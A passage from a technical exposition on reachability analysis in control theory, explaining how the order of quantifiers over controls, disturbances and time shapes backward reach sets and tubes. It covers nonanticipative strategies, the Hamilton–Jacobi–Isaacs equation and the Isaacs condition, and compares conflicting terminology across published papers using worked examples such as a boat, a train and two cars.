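|x₁| ≤ 1.5 − 1/(2n).

The extra condition cuts a triangle from each end of the foresight set. Each triangle is 1/(2n) high and 1/n wide at the base, so its area is 1/(4n²). The foresight set has area 4, so the remaining area is 4 − 1/(2n²).

| Pieces n | Corrections | Furthest point east | Area |
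|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 3.875 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.4 | 3.98 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.45 | 3.995 |

One correction guarantees that the boat reaches the mooring area from (1.25, 0), whereas under a blind plan it can miss. The boat needs its full westward movement to reach x₁ = 0.75, where the mooring area extends only 0.25 metres north and south. Under a blind plan, the current can carry it half a metre off the axis. With one correction, the controller measures the drift from the first half, at most 0.25 metres, and cancels it during the second. Only the drift from the second half remains, also at most 0.25 metres. With n pieces, up to 1/(2n) metres of drift from the last piece always go uncorrected, so the tip (1.5, 0) lies outside the set for every n and belongs only to the limit.

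If the controller also knows the current for the piece about to begin, we add before subtracting. The recursion then gives the full foresight set for every n, so a forecast up to the next correction is as good as one for the whole trip.

### Where feedback never catches up with foresight

Corrections make the feedback set as large as the foresight set only if the controller can still act after it measures the disturbance's effect. Suppose an aircraft spends the first half of a time unit positioning itself along a line, then releases an unguided parcel, which the wind moves during the second half. The aircraft can shift the landing point by up to 2 in either direction and the wind by up to 1.5. The landing strip is T = [−1, 1].

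The target and the two ranges are the same as in the one-step interval example. A pilot who knows the wind in advance can allow for it when aiming, so the foresight set is again [−1.5, 1.5].

A pilot with feedback sees the aircraft's position at every moment but must release the parcel before the wind acts. The wind's range is wider than the strip, so for every release point some possible wind carries the parcel outside the strip, and the feedback set is empty. More observations don't help, because the pilot can't learn anything about the wind before the release and can't correct the parcel's path afterward.

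If the same total movements are spread evenly over the whole time unit, a single correction is enough to reach the foresight set. The control contributes up to 1 in each half and the disturbance up to 0.75. Working backward from [−1, 1], we shrink the interval by 0.75 at each end for the disturbance, then extend it by 1 at each end for the control. This gives [−1.25, 1.25] for the second half, and repeating it for the first half gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is the foresight set.

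The parcel example does not contradict the convergence result of Kurzhanski and Varaiya, because that result concerns foresight with corrections, in which each forecast ends at the next correction. If a correction falls at the moment of release, the wind forecast arrives only then, and the max-min set is empty too. The set is also empty if the correction comes after the release but before two thirds of the time unit has passed, because the remaining wind can still move the parcel by more than 1 in either direction.

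The two inputs can also act together throughout and still leave a lasting gap. Let the boat's diamond be a rock that it must avoid at the end of the trip. With foresight the rock is unavoidable only from the segment {0} × [−0.5, 0.5], which has area 0. With feedback the recursion for the unavoidable set is

S ← (S ⊕ (1/n)W) ⊖ (1/n)U.

Each piece turns a diamond with bound r into one with bound r − h, so after n pieces the result is |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.5 for every n. Corrections do not help the boat here. In each piece, the current can cancel any northward or southward movement the boat has just made, which leaves the boat at most half a metre of movement east or west. Without foresight, the boat does not know the current's total drift for the trip, so it may head north with a northward current that then turns south.

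### When the controller knows the disturbance

Assuming that the controller knows future disturbances is too optimistic for unpredictable gusts, but it can sometimes measure or calculate the current disturbance before it acts. Raković, Barić and Morari study this case in *Max–Min Control Problems for Constrained Discrete Time Systems*. At each step, their controller knows the state and the current disturbance, while later disturbances can take any value in W. This applies, for example, when an engineer approximates a known nonlinear system with a simpler piecewise linear model. The approximation error acts as a disturbance, which the controller can calculate from the original equations.

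Their definition reads "for all disturbance sequences there exists a control policy", which on its own looks like full foresight. The information rule excludes that reading, because each control may depend only on the present state and disturbance. The corresponding chain is ∀w₀∃u₀∀w₁∃u₁ …, and the backward rule becomes

S ← {x : ∀w ∈ W ∃u ∈ U, f(x, u, w) ∈ S},

with any constraints on the state and control added inside the brackets. For x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, a state belongs to the new set when Ax lies in (S ⊕ (−BU)) ⊖ W. Raković and colleagues call the result after j steps the j-step max-min controllable set.

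They work out the example x⁺ = 2x + u + w, with U = [−5, 5], W = [−1, 1] and target [−1, 1]. The j-step set is [−4 + 3/2ʲ, 4 − 3/2ʲ], which grows from [−2.5, 2.5] at j = 1 toward [−4, 4] without reaching it. From exactly 4, if the disturbance is w = 1, even the strongest opposing control, u = −5, only holds the state at 4.

Measuring w does not enlarge these sets, because the target is as long as W and quantifier order makes no difference for intervals of at least that length. The ∃u∀w recursion therefore gives the same result. With the target [−0.5, 0.5], measuring w does enlarge the sets: the ∃u∀w set is empty from the first step onward, whereas the max-min sets are [−4 + 3.5/2ʲ, 4 − 3.5/2ʲ] and again approach [−4, 4].

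Some sensors can measure disturbances in advance. A camera can show the curvature of the road ahead of a car, and a wind turbine can measure wind before it arrives. Liu and Ozay (2023), in *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control*, give the controller the present disturbance and the next p − 1, which they call p-step preview. They append the previewed values to the state, so the only unknown at each step is the new value that enters the preview. The usual ∃u∀w recursion then applies to the longer state. They want to keep the system within its constraints indefinitely. For linear systems, under some conditions on stability and the shape of the constraints, they prove that the remaining benefit of a longer preview decays exponentially with p.

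Liu and Ozay compare preview lengths p by dropping the previewed disturbances and keeping only the original state. The comparison includes a state if a safe controller exists for some initial preview. The limit for long previews is therefore the set of states that the controller could keep safe if it also chose the disturbances. An engineer who can't choose the forecast needs the states that are safe for every initial preview, which can be a much smaller set.

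In the system x⁺ = 2x + u + w, with u in [−1, 1] and w in [−0.5, 0.5], suppose x must stay in [−1, 1]. Without preview, the controller can keep the state in [−0.5, 0.5]. With one-step preview, every state in [−1, 1] is safe for some forecast, but only those in [−0.5, 0.5] are still safe for every forecast. At x = 1, the controller can bring the state back to 0.5 if the forecast is w = −0.5, but if the forecast is w = 0.5, the next state will be at least 1.5 whatever the controller does.

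## Strategies in continuous time, and the conflicting names for the sets

In discrete time, the order of the quantifiers shows which input may depend on which. In continuous time, the control and the disturbance both act at every instant, with no gap between one choice and the next. A controller that measures the state continuously detects the effect of a gust as soon as the gust begins. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* points out that such a controller can respond to the disturbance arbitrarily fast, even if the definition puts the controller's choice "first".

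If each side instead follows a feedback law, u = k(x) and w = m(x), and both laws can jump as the state changes, the equation ẋ = f(x, k(x), m(x)) may have no solution, or several. Bernhard (2013) notes in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* that feedback is essential to differential games, which Rufus Isaacs began to study in the 1950s, but difficult to define exactly. The usual remedy is to let one side pick a function of time and the other pick a rule for answering it.

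### Nonanticipative strategies

Let the run start at a time t < 0 and end at time 0. A strategy for the disturbance is a rule γ that assigns to every control function u(·) a disturbance function, written γ[u](·). It is nonanticipative if it never uses the future of u(·). Bansal and colleagues express this as a condition on pairs of controls: if u(·) and û(·) agree from t up to some time s, then γ[u](·) and γ[û](·) must also agree from t up to s. (Exceptions on a set of instants with total length zero do not count.)

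For example, if both inputs range over [−1, 1], the rule γ[u](s) = −u(s) is nonanticipative, and so is a rule that copies the control with a delay. A rule that sets the disturbance to the average of the control over the whole run is not, because two controls that agree only in the first half of the run can produce different disturbances from the start.

The definition permits the rule γ[u](s) = −u(s), which uses the control's value at the same instant s. This gives the disturbance a small information advantage. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, describes the same arrangement for two cars, where the pursuer has the strategy and tries to come within a distance β of the evader. At each instant the evader knows the state and how the pursuer would answer any steering input, while the pursuer knows the state and the steering input that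 the evader actually uses.

### Reading "for all strategies there exists a control"

With strategies, the two standard backward sets for a target T are

- for an unsafe target, ∃γ ∀u(·): some disturbance strategy brings the state into T at time 0 against every control;
- for a goal, ∀γ ∃u(·): against every disturbance strategy, some control brings the state into T at time 0.

The second formula looks like ∀w∃u, the order in which the controller knows the disturbance before choosing. The lecture slides *HJB, HJI, and reachability analysis* (Stanford ASL, 2022) describe it as "for all disturbances, there exists a control". This wording is misleading because γ is a rule, not a disturbance. An earlier slide in the same lecture correctly gives the disturbance the advantage, because it can react to the control immediately.

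A single step shows what the formula means. Let γ be any function from U to W, and compare two claims about a state x:

- for every γ, some u puts f(x, u, γ(u)) in T;
- some u puts f(x, u, w) in T for every w.

"For all strategies there exists a control" is equivalent to ∃u∀w. If one control u* works for every w, it works whatever value γ(u*) has. Conversely, if no control works for every w, then each u has some w that keeps the next state out of T. Let γ map each u to such a w. Every control then fails against this γ. By the same argument, "there exists a strategy for all controls" is equivalent to ∀u∃w, the condition for the unavoidable set.

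The system x⁺ = x + u + w, with both inputs in [−1, 1] and the point target 0, shows the difference. At x = 0, the control u = −w reaches the target for every fixed disturbance w. Suppose instead that the disturbance follows the strategy γ(u), which is 1 when u ≥ 0 and −1 when u < 0. Then |u + γ(u)| ≥ 1 for every u, so no control reaches the target.

Over N steps, a nonanticipative strategy consists of functions w₀ = γ₀(u₀), w₁ = γ₁(u₀, u₁), and so on. Applying the one-step argument at each step, from the last to the first, turns ∀γ∃u(·) into the feedback chain ∃u₀∀w₀∃u₁∀w₁ …. The formula describes feedback only because γ cannot depend on future inputs. If it could, the formula would mean ∃u(·)∀w(·), and the controller would have to choose all its inputs without observing the disturbance.

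The nesting of blind plans, feedback and foresight also holds with strategies:

∃u(·)∀w(·) ⊆ ∀γ∃u(·) ⊆ ∀w(·)∃u(·).

A successful blind plan works against every strategy, and a strategy may ignore the control and always return the same function w(·).

Dropping the strategy from a definition can therefore enlarge the set. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* defines the discriminating kernel, the largest set of states from which a controller can stay within its constraints, with the phrase "for every nonanticipative disturbance there exists a feedback control". In their survey of related concepts, Wetzlinger and Althoff restate this definition with ordinary disturbance functions instead of strategies. Read literally, their version lets the controller foresee the disturbance. In the example of the boat avoiding a rock, such foresight shrank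 the unavoidable set to a line segment.

### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation

To compute the backward set for an unsafe target, replace the yes-or-no question of entering T with a number. With ℓ again zero or negative exactly on T, define

V(x, t) = inf_γ sup_{u(·)} ℓ(x(0)),

where the run starts from x at time t. The control tries to make the final value of ℓ large, and the disturbance tries to make it small. (The symbols inf and sup stand for the minimum and maximum, or for their limits if no choice attains them.) The backward set is then the set of states with V(x, t) ≤ 0.

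Stanford ASL derives an equation for V by looking at a short time Δt. Both inputs are nearly constant over this time, and the state moves by about f(x, u, w)Δt. If ∇V is the gradient of V, the list of its rates of change in each state variable, then

V(x, t) ≈ min_γ max_u [V(x, t) + Δt (∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, u, γ(u)))].

A strategy can pick the best w separately for each u, so the minimum over strategies of the maximum over controls equals the maximum over controls of the minimum over disturbance values. This is the one-step equivalence again, now for numbers. Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides, dividing by Δt and letting Δt shrink to zero gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation

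∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w) = 0, with V(x, 0) = ℓ(x).

The max-min term is the Hamiltonian. Writing p for the gradient, it depends only on x and p, and the quantifier order survives in the order of its two operators. The outer operator belongs to the input that commits first, and the inner one to the input that may respond:

| Target | Disturbance responds to control | Control responds to disturbance |
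|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: the control maximises | max_u min_w p · f | min_w max_u p · f |
| Goal: the control minimises | min_u max_w p · f | max_w min_u p · f |

To check a published Hamiltonian, a reader therefore has to identify which input maximises and which operator is on the inside. CMU Intent Lab's *FAQs* give the Hamiltonian as max-min over the control and the disturbance, then use min-max for a collision-avoidance example. The min-max form suits collision avoidance only if V has the opposite sign, positive where the cars are too close. If V is negative there, this form would steer the controlled car toward the collision.

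The equation also gives a controller. Outside the backward set, the formula with strategies guarantees only that for each γ, some control function succeeds. That function may depend on γ, which a real controller doesn't have access to. Bansal and colleagues obtain a control law that depends only on the state and the time by choosing the u that attains the maximum in max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w).

V often has kinks, where ∇V doesn't exist and the equation has no ordinary meaning. Mathematicians instead use viscosity solutions, which are defined by testing the equation at a kink with smooth functions that touch V from above or below. Bardi (2016), in *PDEs for differential games*, credits L. C. Evans and P. E. Souganidis with showing in 1984 that the values of games with such strategies are viscosity solutions.

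Boundary states need separate treatment. Mitchell warns that the set from which the evader wins is not simply the complement of the pursuer's set. Mitchell also reports that André Platzer found a circular step in the proof of a lemma that Mitchell and colleagues published in 2005. An earlier version of the lemma, with a slightly weaker claim and a strict inequality, still holds.

### The Isaacs condition

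Max-min never exceeds min-max, and the Isaacs condition requires the two to be equal for the Hamiltonian:

max_u min_w p · f(x, u, w) = min_w max_u p · f(x, u, w) for every x and p.

The corresponding condition for a goal swaps max and min. Replacing p with −p turns one condition into the other, so the two are equivalent. When they hold, the equation and V are the same whichever input responds to the other.

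The condition holds for separable dynamics, in which the control and the disturbance enter through different terms:

f(x, u, w) = f₀(x) + f₁(x, u) + f₂(x, w).

Both sides of the condition then equal

p · f₀(x) + max_u p · f₁(x, u) + min_w p · f₂(x, w).

The best control value doesn't depend on w, and the best disturbance value doesn't depend on u. Neither player therefore gains by seeing the other's current input, and Mitchell notes that the strategy formulation becomes equivalent to state feedback for both players.

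Mitchell's two cars are separable. Both drive at speed 1, with turning rates ω_e for the evader and ω_p for the pursuer, each between −1 and 1. In coordinates fixed to the evader, let (x₁, x₂) be the pursuer's relative position and x₃ its relative heading. Then

ẋ₁ = −1 + cos x₃ + ω_e x₂,
ẋ₂ = sin x₃ − ω_e x₁,
ẋ₃ = ω_p − ω_e.

In p · f, the evader's turning rate multiplies p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃ and the pursuer's multiplies p₃. The evader maximises and the pursuer minimises, so the Hamiltonian is

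p₁(cos x₃ − 1) + p₂ sin x₃ + |p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − |p₃|.

Each car turns as sharply as it can, in the direction given by the sign of its coefficient. If p₃ = 0, the Hamiltonian does not determine the pursuer's turning rate, and the exact solution, found by A. W. Merz in 1972, includes segments on which the pursuer drives straight. Mitchell proposes the problem as a benchmark because a program can calculate points on the boundary of the set almost to the limit of standard computer arithmetic. The boundary has sharp edges, so the problem also tests how a method handles kinks.

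Linear systems are separable, and so are the nonlinear systems that Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024), in *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, study. Their first example is the Van der Pol oscillator, where u and w enter only as the sum u + w in the second equation, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ ½. For a goal, the inputs contribute

min_u max_w p₂(u + w) = −|p₂| + ½|p₂| = −½|p₂|.

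This is what a control limited to ½ would contribute with no disturbance. The disturbance cancels half of the control's range, and V is the same as for the undisturbed system with that weaker control.

The equation also does not always show how a controller fails. For the earlier system ẋ = u + w with the single point 0 as the goal and ℓ(x) = |x|, the Hamiltonian is −½|p| and V is zero at the start for every x in [−0.5, 0.5], even though no finite number of corrections guarantees arrival. Here V = 0 means only that the controller can make its worst-case miss arbitrarily small by correcting more often.

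### A system in which the order matters at every instant

Consider

ẋ = (u − w)², with u and w in [−1, 1],

and let the unsafe set be x ≥ 1, with a horizon of 2 time units. The state never decreases, so once it becomes unsafe it remains unsafe.

Suppose the disturbance may depend on the present control. Setting w = −1 when u ≥ 0 and w = 1 when u < 0 gives the rate (1 + |u|)². This rate is at least 1 for every u, so the state rises by at least 2 over the horizon, and no control keeps it safe if x₀ ≥ −1. If x₀ < −1, the control u = 0 keeps the state safe, because the rate (0 − w)² is then never more than 1.

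If the control may instead depend on the present disturbance, setting u = w keeps the state still. The unavoidable set then contains only the states with x₀ ≥ 1, which are already unsafe. The interval [−1, 1) therefore belongs to the unavoidable set when the control cannot depend on the present disturbance, and to the safe set when it can. From x₀ = −0.5, for instance, the state reaches at least 1.5 in the first case and stays at −0.5 in the second.

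The Hamiltonian shows the same split. With ℓ(x) = 1 − x, the gradient p is −1, and

max_u min_w −(u − w)² = −1, but min_w max_u −(u − w)² = 0.

The first value gives V(x, t) = 1 − x + t, so at t = −2 the condition V ≤ 0 becomes x ≥ −1. The second gives V(x, t) = 1 − x at every time, so V ≤ 0 only when x ≥ 1.

Correcting more often doesn't close this gap, although it does for linear systems with convex sets and a large enough target. A controller that commits without a forecast faces growth at a rate of at least 1 in every piece, however short, whereas one with a forecast can match w in every piece and prevent all growth.

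Nor does the worst case depend on a disturbance that can literally observe u. Suppose that w switches at random between −1 and 1, with equal probability and too quickly for the controller to follow. The expected rate is

½(u − 1)² + ½(u + 1)² = 1 + u²,

so no control brings the expected growth below 1. Unless a sensor reports w before the control acts, an engineer should count only x₀ < −1 as safe.

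Separable dynamics are sufficient for the Isaacs condition but not necessary. Suppose an actuator delivers between 0.5 and 1.5 times the commanded input, so that ẋ = (1 + w)u with u in [−1, 1] and w in [−0.5, 0.5]. The inputs multiply each other, but max-min and min-max both give ½|p|. A minimax theorem covers this case because U and W are convex and compact and the rate is affine in each input when the other is fixed. Without convexity, the condition can fail. If ẋ = uw and each input can only be −1 or 1, max-min gives −|p| and min-max gives |p|. If both inputs can take any value in [−1, 1], each order gives 0.

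### What the published names mean

The terms "minimal" and "maximal" were first used for systems with a single input. In his earlier comparison of forward and backward reachability, Mitchell calls a set maximal if a trajectory has to reach the target under at least one input (∃), which makes the set as large as possible, and minimal if it has to reach the target under every input (∀). The names don't specify whether the input is a control or a disturbance. *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2019) applies ∀ to a disturbance in the minimal set, while Wetzlinger and Althoff's minimal reachability applies it to the control, which is meant to keep the trajectory out of an unsafe target.

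In *Basics of Reachability Analysis*, the names "max-min" and "min-max" come from the distance to the target, so max stands for ∀ and min for ∃. Wetzlinger and Althoff report that a 2011 paper by A. A. Kurzhanskiy and P. Varaiya uses min for ∀ and max for ∃, which reverses the two names.

Every condition in the table ends with the state entering the target, unless otherwise noted in its row. The symbol γ denotes a nonanticipative strategy for the disturbance.

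| Name | Condition | Who knows what |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal set, one input (Mitchell) | ∃u(·) | There is no second input |
| Minimal set, one input (Mitchell) | ∀u(·) | There is no second input |
| Hamilton–Jacobi maximal set, for a goal | ∀γ ∃u(·) | The disturbance knows the past and present control |
| Hamilton–Jacobi minimal set, for an unsafe target | ∃γ ∀u(·) | The disturbance knows the past and present control |
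| Robust maximal reachable set (*Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*) | ∀γ ∃u(·), with u a feedback control | The control knows the state; the disturbance also knows the present control |
| Open-loop max-min set (Kurzhanski and Varaiya; *Basics of Reachability Analysis*) | ∀w(·) ∃u(·) | The control knows the whole disturbance in advance |
| Open-loop min-max set (Kurzhanski and Varaiya; *Basics of Reachability Analysis*) | ∃u(·) ∀w(·) | The control follows a blind plan |
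| "Minmax" set (Kurzhanskiy and Varaiya, 2011) | ∀w ∃u | The control may depend on the disturbance |
| "Maxmin" set (Kurzhanskiy and Varaiya, 2011) | ∃u ∀w | The control may not depend on the disturbance |
| AE set, for an unsafe target (Wetzlinger and Althoff) | ∀u(·) ∃w(·) | The disturbance may depend on the whole control plan |
| EA set, for a goal (Wetzlinger and Althoff) | ∃u(·) ∀w(·) | The control follows a blind plan |
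| AE set, forward (Goubault and Putot) | ∀w(·) ∃u(·) ∃x₀: the trajectory from x₀ ends at the given state | The control and the initial state may depend on the whole disturbance |

The A in AE thus refers to the control in Wetzlinger and Althoff's paper and to the disturbance in Goubault and Putot's. Goubault and Putot note that their order is the reverse of the classical one. *Basics of Reachability Analysis* labels both of its forward sets with feedback "maxmin", which is a misprint, because the second definition has the quantifiers of the min-max set.

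Mitchell calls his two-car set a "robust controlled" backward reach tube, meaning that the pursuer can reach the target despite the evader. But the pursuer has the strategy, and therefore the information advantage. This is conservative if the pursuer is the disturbance and the target is a collision. If an engineer reuses the definition for a controller that must reach a goal, the controller gets the advantage instead. The advantage does not change the set for the two cars, because their dynamics are separable, but in a system like ẋ = (u − w)² it can add states from which a controller without that advantage fails.

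Even when the Isaacs condition holds, the Hamilton–Jacobi maximal set cannot replace Wetzlinger and Althoff's EA set, because the condition concerns only whether the control or the disturbance responds to the other at a given instant. The boat's dynamics are separable, so the condition holds, but feedback succeeds from some states where every control plan fixed in advance can fail.

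## Time as a further quantified variable: reach sets and reach tubes

Most of the sets so far require the state to be in T at one given time. A reach tube requires this only at some time, so the arrival time becomes another variable quantified by "there exists". Its position in the quantifier order matters as much as the positions of the inputs.

Write x(s) for the state after time s has passed, and let the horizon have length τ. For an unsafe target, the two definitions are

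- reach set at time s: ∀u(·)∃w(·): x(s) ∈ T;
- reach tube: ∀u(·)∃w(·)∃s ∈ [0, τ]: x(s) ∈ T.

For a goal, both lines use ∃u(·)∀w(·) instead of ∀u(·)∃w(·). In the reach set, s is fixed before either input, so both inputs can depend on it. In the tube, s is chosen last and can differ for each pair of inputs.

Definitions with strategies put the time quantifier in the same place. *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* (2025) defines the tube for a goal by ∀γ∃u(·)∃s. *Online Control Synthesis for Uncertain Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) allows any arrival window [a, b], which suits instructions such as "reach the charger between minute 10 and minute 15". Setting a = b gives a reach set, and setting a = 0 gives the usual tube.

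### Moving the time quantifier

An obvious way to compute a tube is to take the union of the reach sets for all times in the horizon. A state belongs to this union if it is in the reach set for some time s, so ∃s comes first in the union's formula, whereas it comes last in the tube's.

Mitchell's Proposition 1 shows that the union of the reach sets equals the reach tube for maximal reachability with a single input. The union's condition is ∃s∃u(·) and the tube's is ∃u(·)∃s, and adjacent existential quantifiers can be swapped. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) give the full proof in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*. The proof otherwise uses only the fact that the system's equation does not change with time, so a run can be shifted to start earlier or later.

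For minimal reachability, Mitchell's Proposition 2 shows only that the union of the reach sets lies inside the reach tube. If every input puts the state in T at the same time s, then each input puts it there at some time. The converse can fail because different inputs may put the state in T at different times, with no time common to all of them.

Mitchell notes that systems with a control and a disturbance have the same problem, and Wetzlinger and Althoff state the inclusion for both of their quantifier orders. In each case, ∃s can move forward past another ∃ but not past a ∀. For an unsafe target, the order is ∀u∃w∃s, so ∃s can move past ∃w but not past ∀u. For a goal, the order is ∃u∀w∃s, so ∃s cannot move past ∀w.

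### A train with a variable speed

Let

ẋ = u, with u in [1, 2], T = [0, 1] and a horizon of 2.

A train moves to the right through a station one kilometre long, and its speed can vary between 1 and 2. The distances it can have travelled after time s are exactly those from s to 2s.

A starting position x is in the minimal reach set at time s if all possible positions at that time lie in the station. The slowest train must have arrived, so x + s ≥ 0, and the fastest must not have left, so x + 2s ≤ 1. The reach set is therefore [−s, 1 − 2s]. It shrinks from [0, 1] at s = 0 to the single point −1 at s = 1, and is empty at every later time. The union of these sets over all s is [−1, 1].

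The minimal tube is larger. A train that starts to the left of the station can't pass it without entering it, so if the slowest train enters the station within the horizon, a train at any other permitted speed does too. This holds for starting positions from −2 onward, and the tube is [−2, 1].

A train starting from x = −2 at speed 2 is in the station from time 1 to time 1.5, while a train starting there at speed 1 arrives only at time 2. The possible positions come closest to fitting into the station at s = 5/3, when they fill the interval [−1/3, 4/3] and extend a third of a kilometre past each end of the station. With a longer horizon τ, the tube grows to [−τ, 1], but the union stays at [−1, 1].

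Maximal reachability has no such gap. The states from which some speed puts the train in the station at time s form the interval [−2s, 1 − s]. The union of these intervals over the horizon is [−4, 1], which is also the maximal tube.

An arrival window [a, b] shows what happens between the two extremes. A train misses the station throughout the window only if it is still short of the station at time b or already past it at time a. The states from which every speed gives a visit within the window are therefore

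[−b, 1 − 2a].

Suppose a program divides the time horizon into windows, computes this set exactly for each, and takes the union. Two windows of length 1 give [−1, 1] and [−2, −1], which together make up the whole tube. Four windows of length 0.5 give only [−1.5, 1] and the isolated point −2. As the windows get shorter, the union approaches [−1, 1], so dividing time more finely makes the result worse.

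Goubault and colleagues prove the general rule that if the last quantifier is ∃ and a ∀ comes before it, splitting the range of the last variable and taking the union of the results gives only an inner approximation. In their earlier example x + y = 0, with x and y in [−1, 1], if the range of y is split at 0, neither half contains a suitable y for every x.

They also use the late choice of time, which they call "time relaxation", to make an exact point reachable despite a disturbance. If we shrink the station to the single point 0, every minimal slice after s = 0 is empty, but the tube is [−2, 0], since every train that starts in this interval passes through 0 at some moment. Because time is a single number, the relaxation can compensate for a disturbance along the direction of travel, but not for one that pushes a vehicle sideways past the point.

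The same gap appears in discrete time. Let x⁺ = x + u, with u equal to 1 or 2 and T = {0, 1}. The recursion for reach sets replaces S with the states that both inputs take into S. Starting from T, it gives {−1} after one step and the empty set after two, so the union is {−1, 0, 1}. For the tube, the program adds T back at every step:

S ← T ∪ {x : ∀u, x + u ∈ S}.

This gives {−1, 0, 1} and then {−2, −1, 0, 1}. From −2, the slow input leads to −1 and the fast one straight to 0. Both inputs are valid in the recursion because −1 and 0 are in the previous set.

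### Why stacked slices miss unavoidable states

Now suppose the station is blocked and u is the driver's choice of speed. From x = −1.5 a collision within the horizon is certain, yet no slice contains this state. A train travelling at speed 1 is short of the station at every time up to 1.4, and a train travelling at speed 2 is past it at every time from 1.4 on. So for each time, some speed puts the train outside the station at that time, but no speed profile keeps it outside throughout the horizon. A program that assumes a collision is avoidable from every state outside the union of the slices would wrongly classify −1.5 as safe.

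Mitchell's Proposition 4, the single-input result used earlier for avoidable states, therefore concerns the tube. Every initial state has a safe input if and only if the minimal backward tube contains no initial states. The corresponding test on reach sets is necessary but not sufficient, because an input that puts the trajectory outside the unsafe set at a late time may have driven it through that set earlier. Of the minimal forward and backward sets and tubes, only the backward tube determines whether a safe input exists.

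This restriction does not apply if the system has to be safe under every input. Mitchell shows that an engineer can then use any maximal reach tube, or all the maximal reach sets up to the horizon, because their definitions use only the quantifier "there exists".

The error also appears in the value function V. For a tube, V uses the smallest value of ℓ along the trajectory instead of its final value. Let ℓ be the signed distance to the station. At x = −2, the driver can at best touch the station's edge at time 2, so max_u min_s ℓ(x(s)) = 0 and the state belongs to the tube. Stacking slices instead computes min_s max_u ℓ(x(s)) = 1/3, the overhang found above, and wrongly classifies the state as avoidable because this value is positive.

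Avoiding T for the whole horizon means staying in its complement, so time is quantified with "for all". *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* calls the set from which a controller can stay in a given region a "backward stay tube". This tube lies inside the reach set for every time in the horizon, and therefore inside the intersection of those sets. When the region is everything outside the station, the train at −1.5 is in the intersection but not in the stay tube.

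The slices sometimes suffice. In a planar example from Mitchell, a vehicle moves right at speed 1 and chooses a vertical speed between −1 and 1. The obstacle extends from 5 to 7 horizontally and from −2 to 2 vertically, and the vehicle cannot avoid it from a triangle in front of it with its tip at (3, 0). Every input brings the vehicle to the obstacle's near side at the same moment, so the union of the slices is exactly the tube. The slices also suffice if the state can never leave T once it has entered. For instance, in the earlier system ẋ = (u − w)² with unsafe set x ≥ 1, the reach set at the final time contains every earlier one.

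Chen and colleagues state a much broader condition, that the union equals the minimal tube whenever no slice in the horizon is empty. This holds for the train up to a horizon of 1 but is false in general. For example, it fails if the railway line extends to a terminus at x = 10, trains slow down only beyond x = 5 and stop at the terminus, and the terminus is part of the unsafe set. A train at the terminus stays there, so no slice is ever empty. A train that starts at −2 gets no further than 2 within the horizon, so it is still in the tube but in none of the slices. The proof wrongly treats a state that enters T under one control as though it entered T under every control.

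The error matters because Chen and colleagues have a good reason to work with slices. Splitting a large system into smaller ones cut the calculation of one reach set for a three-variable car model from about 80 minutes to about 30 seconds. Tubes for the smaller systems cannot be combined in the same way, because a car may be level with an obstacle east–west at one time and north–south at another without ever hitting it. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the slices separately at each time, then take the union over all times. For the car, the result agrees with a direct calculation. They had no direct calculation to compare for a six-variable quadrotor, and there the general theory guarantees only that their unsafe tube lies inside the true one, so it may miss some unsafe states.

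### The same union for a goal

Suppose instead that the station is the train's goal and the train's speed is a disturbance. The union is again [−1, 1] and the tube is [−2, 1], but leaving out the states in [−2, −1) is now safe, because every state in the union reaches the goal whatever the speed. The union is therefore a valid inner approximation of the tube. Chen and colleagues prove this for systems with a control and a disturbance strategy, and describe the error as "a conservatism in the right direction".

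The smaller set also gives a stronger guarantee. A train that starts at −1 is certain to be in the station at time 1, so a loading machine can be set to run at that time. A train that starts at −1.5 is certain to pass through the station, but the time isn't known in advance, so the machine needs a sensor to detect the train.

| Target | Tube | Union of slices | Effect of using the union |
|---|---|---|---|
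| Unsafe | ∀u∃w∃s | ∃s∀u∃w | May classify unavoidable states as safe |
| Goal | ∃u∀w∃s | ∃s∃u∀w | May leave out usable starting states |

If a goal problem has no disturbance, or if the control in an unsafe problem is already fixed, the two middle columns agree.

### Separate approximations for a time interval

For this reason, Wetzlinger and Althoff treat time-interval sets separately from time-point sets, and they use a different method for each kind of target. An unsafe target requires an outer approximation, which slices cannot supply. They start from the fact that a state is in the tube exactly when, for each control plan, some disturbance takes it into T at some time. The tube is therefore the intersection, over all control plans, of the sets computed with the plan fixed. For a fixed plan, only ∃w∃s remains, so the union over time is exact.

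No program can compute the set for every control plan, but leaving some sets out of the intersection can only enlarge it, so any finite selection of plans gives a valid outer approximation. Wetzlinger and Althoff compute the full set for the plan that holds the control at the centre of its range. For each coordinate direction, they then choose a plan whose set extends as little as possible in that direction, and use only its furthest extent as a bound. In the train example, the central speed 1.5 gives [−3, 1]. The set for speed 1 extends least to the left, and its bound x ≥ −2 reduces [−3, 1] to [−2, 1], the exact tube. In higher dimensions, a finite number of plans and directions generally leaves some error.

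For a goal, Wetzlinger and Althoff approximate the union of the slices from inside, in short time steps. Shorter steps bring the result closer to the union, but an error relative to the tube can remain however short the steps are. They attribute this error to large disturbances, under which the set of possible states may pass through the target without ever being entirely inside it. They leave open how to describe one set passing through another, which is neither containment nor intersection.

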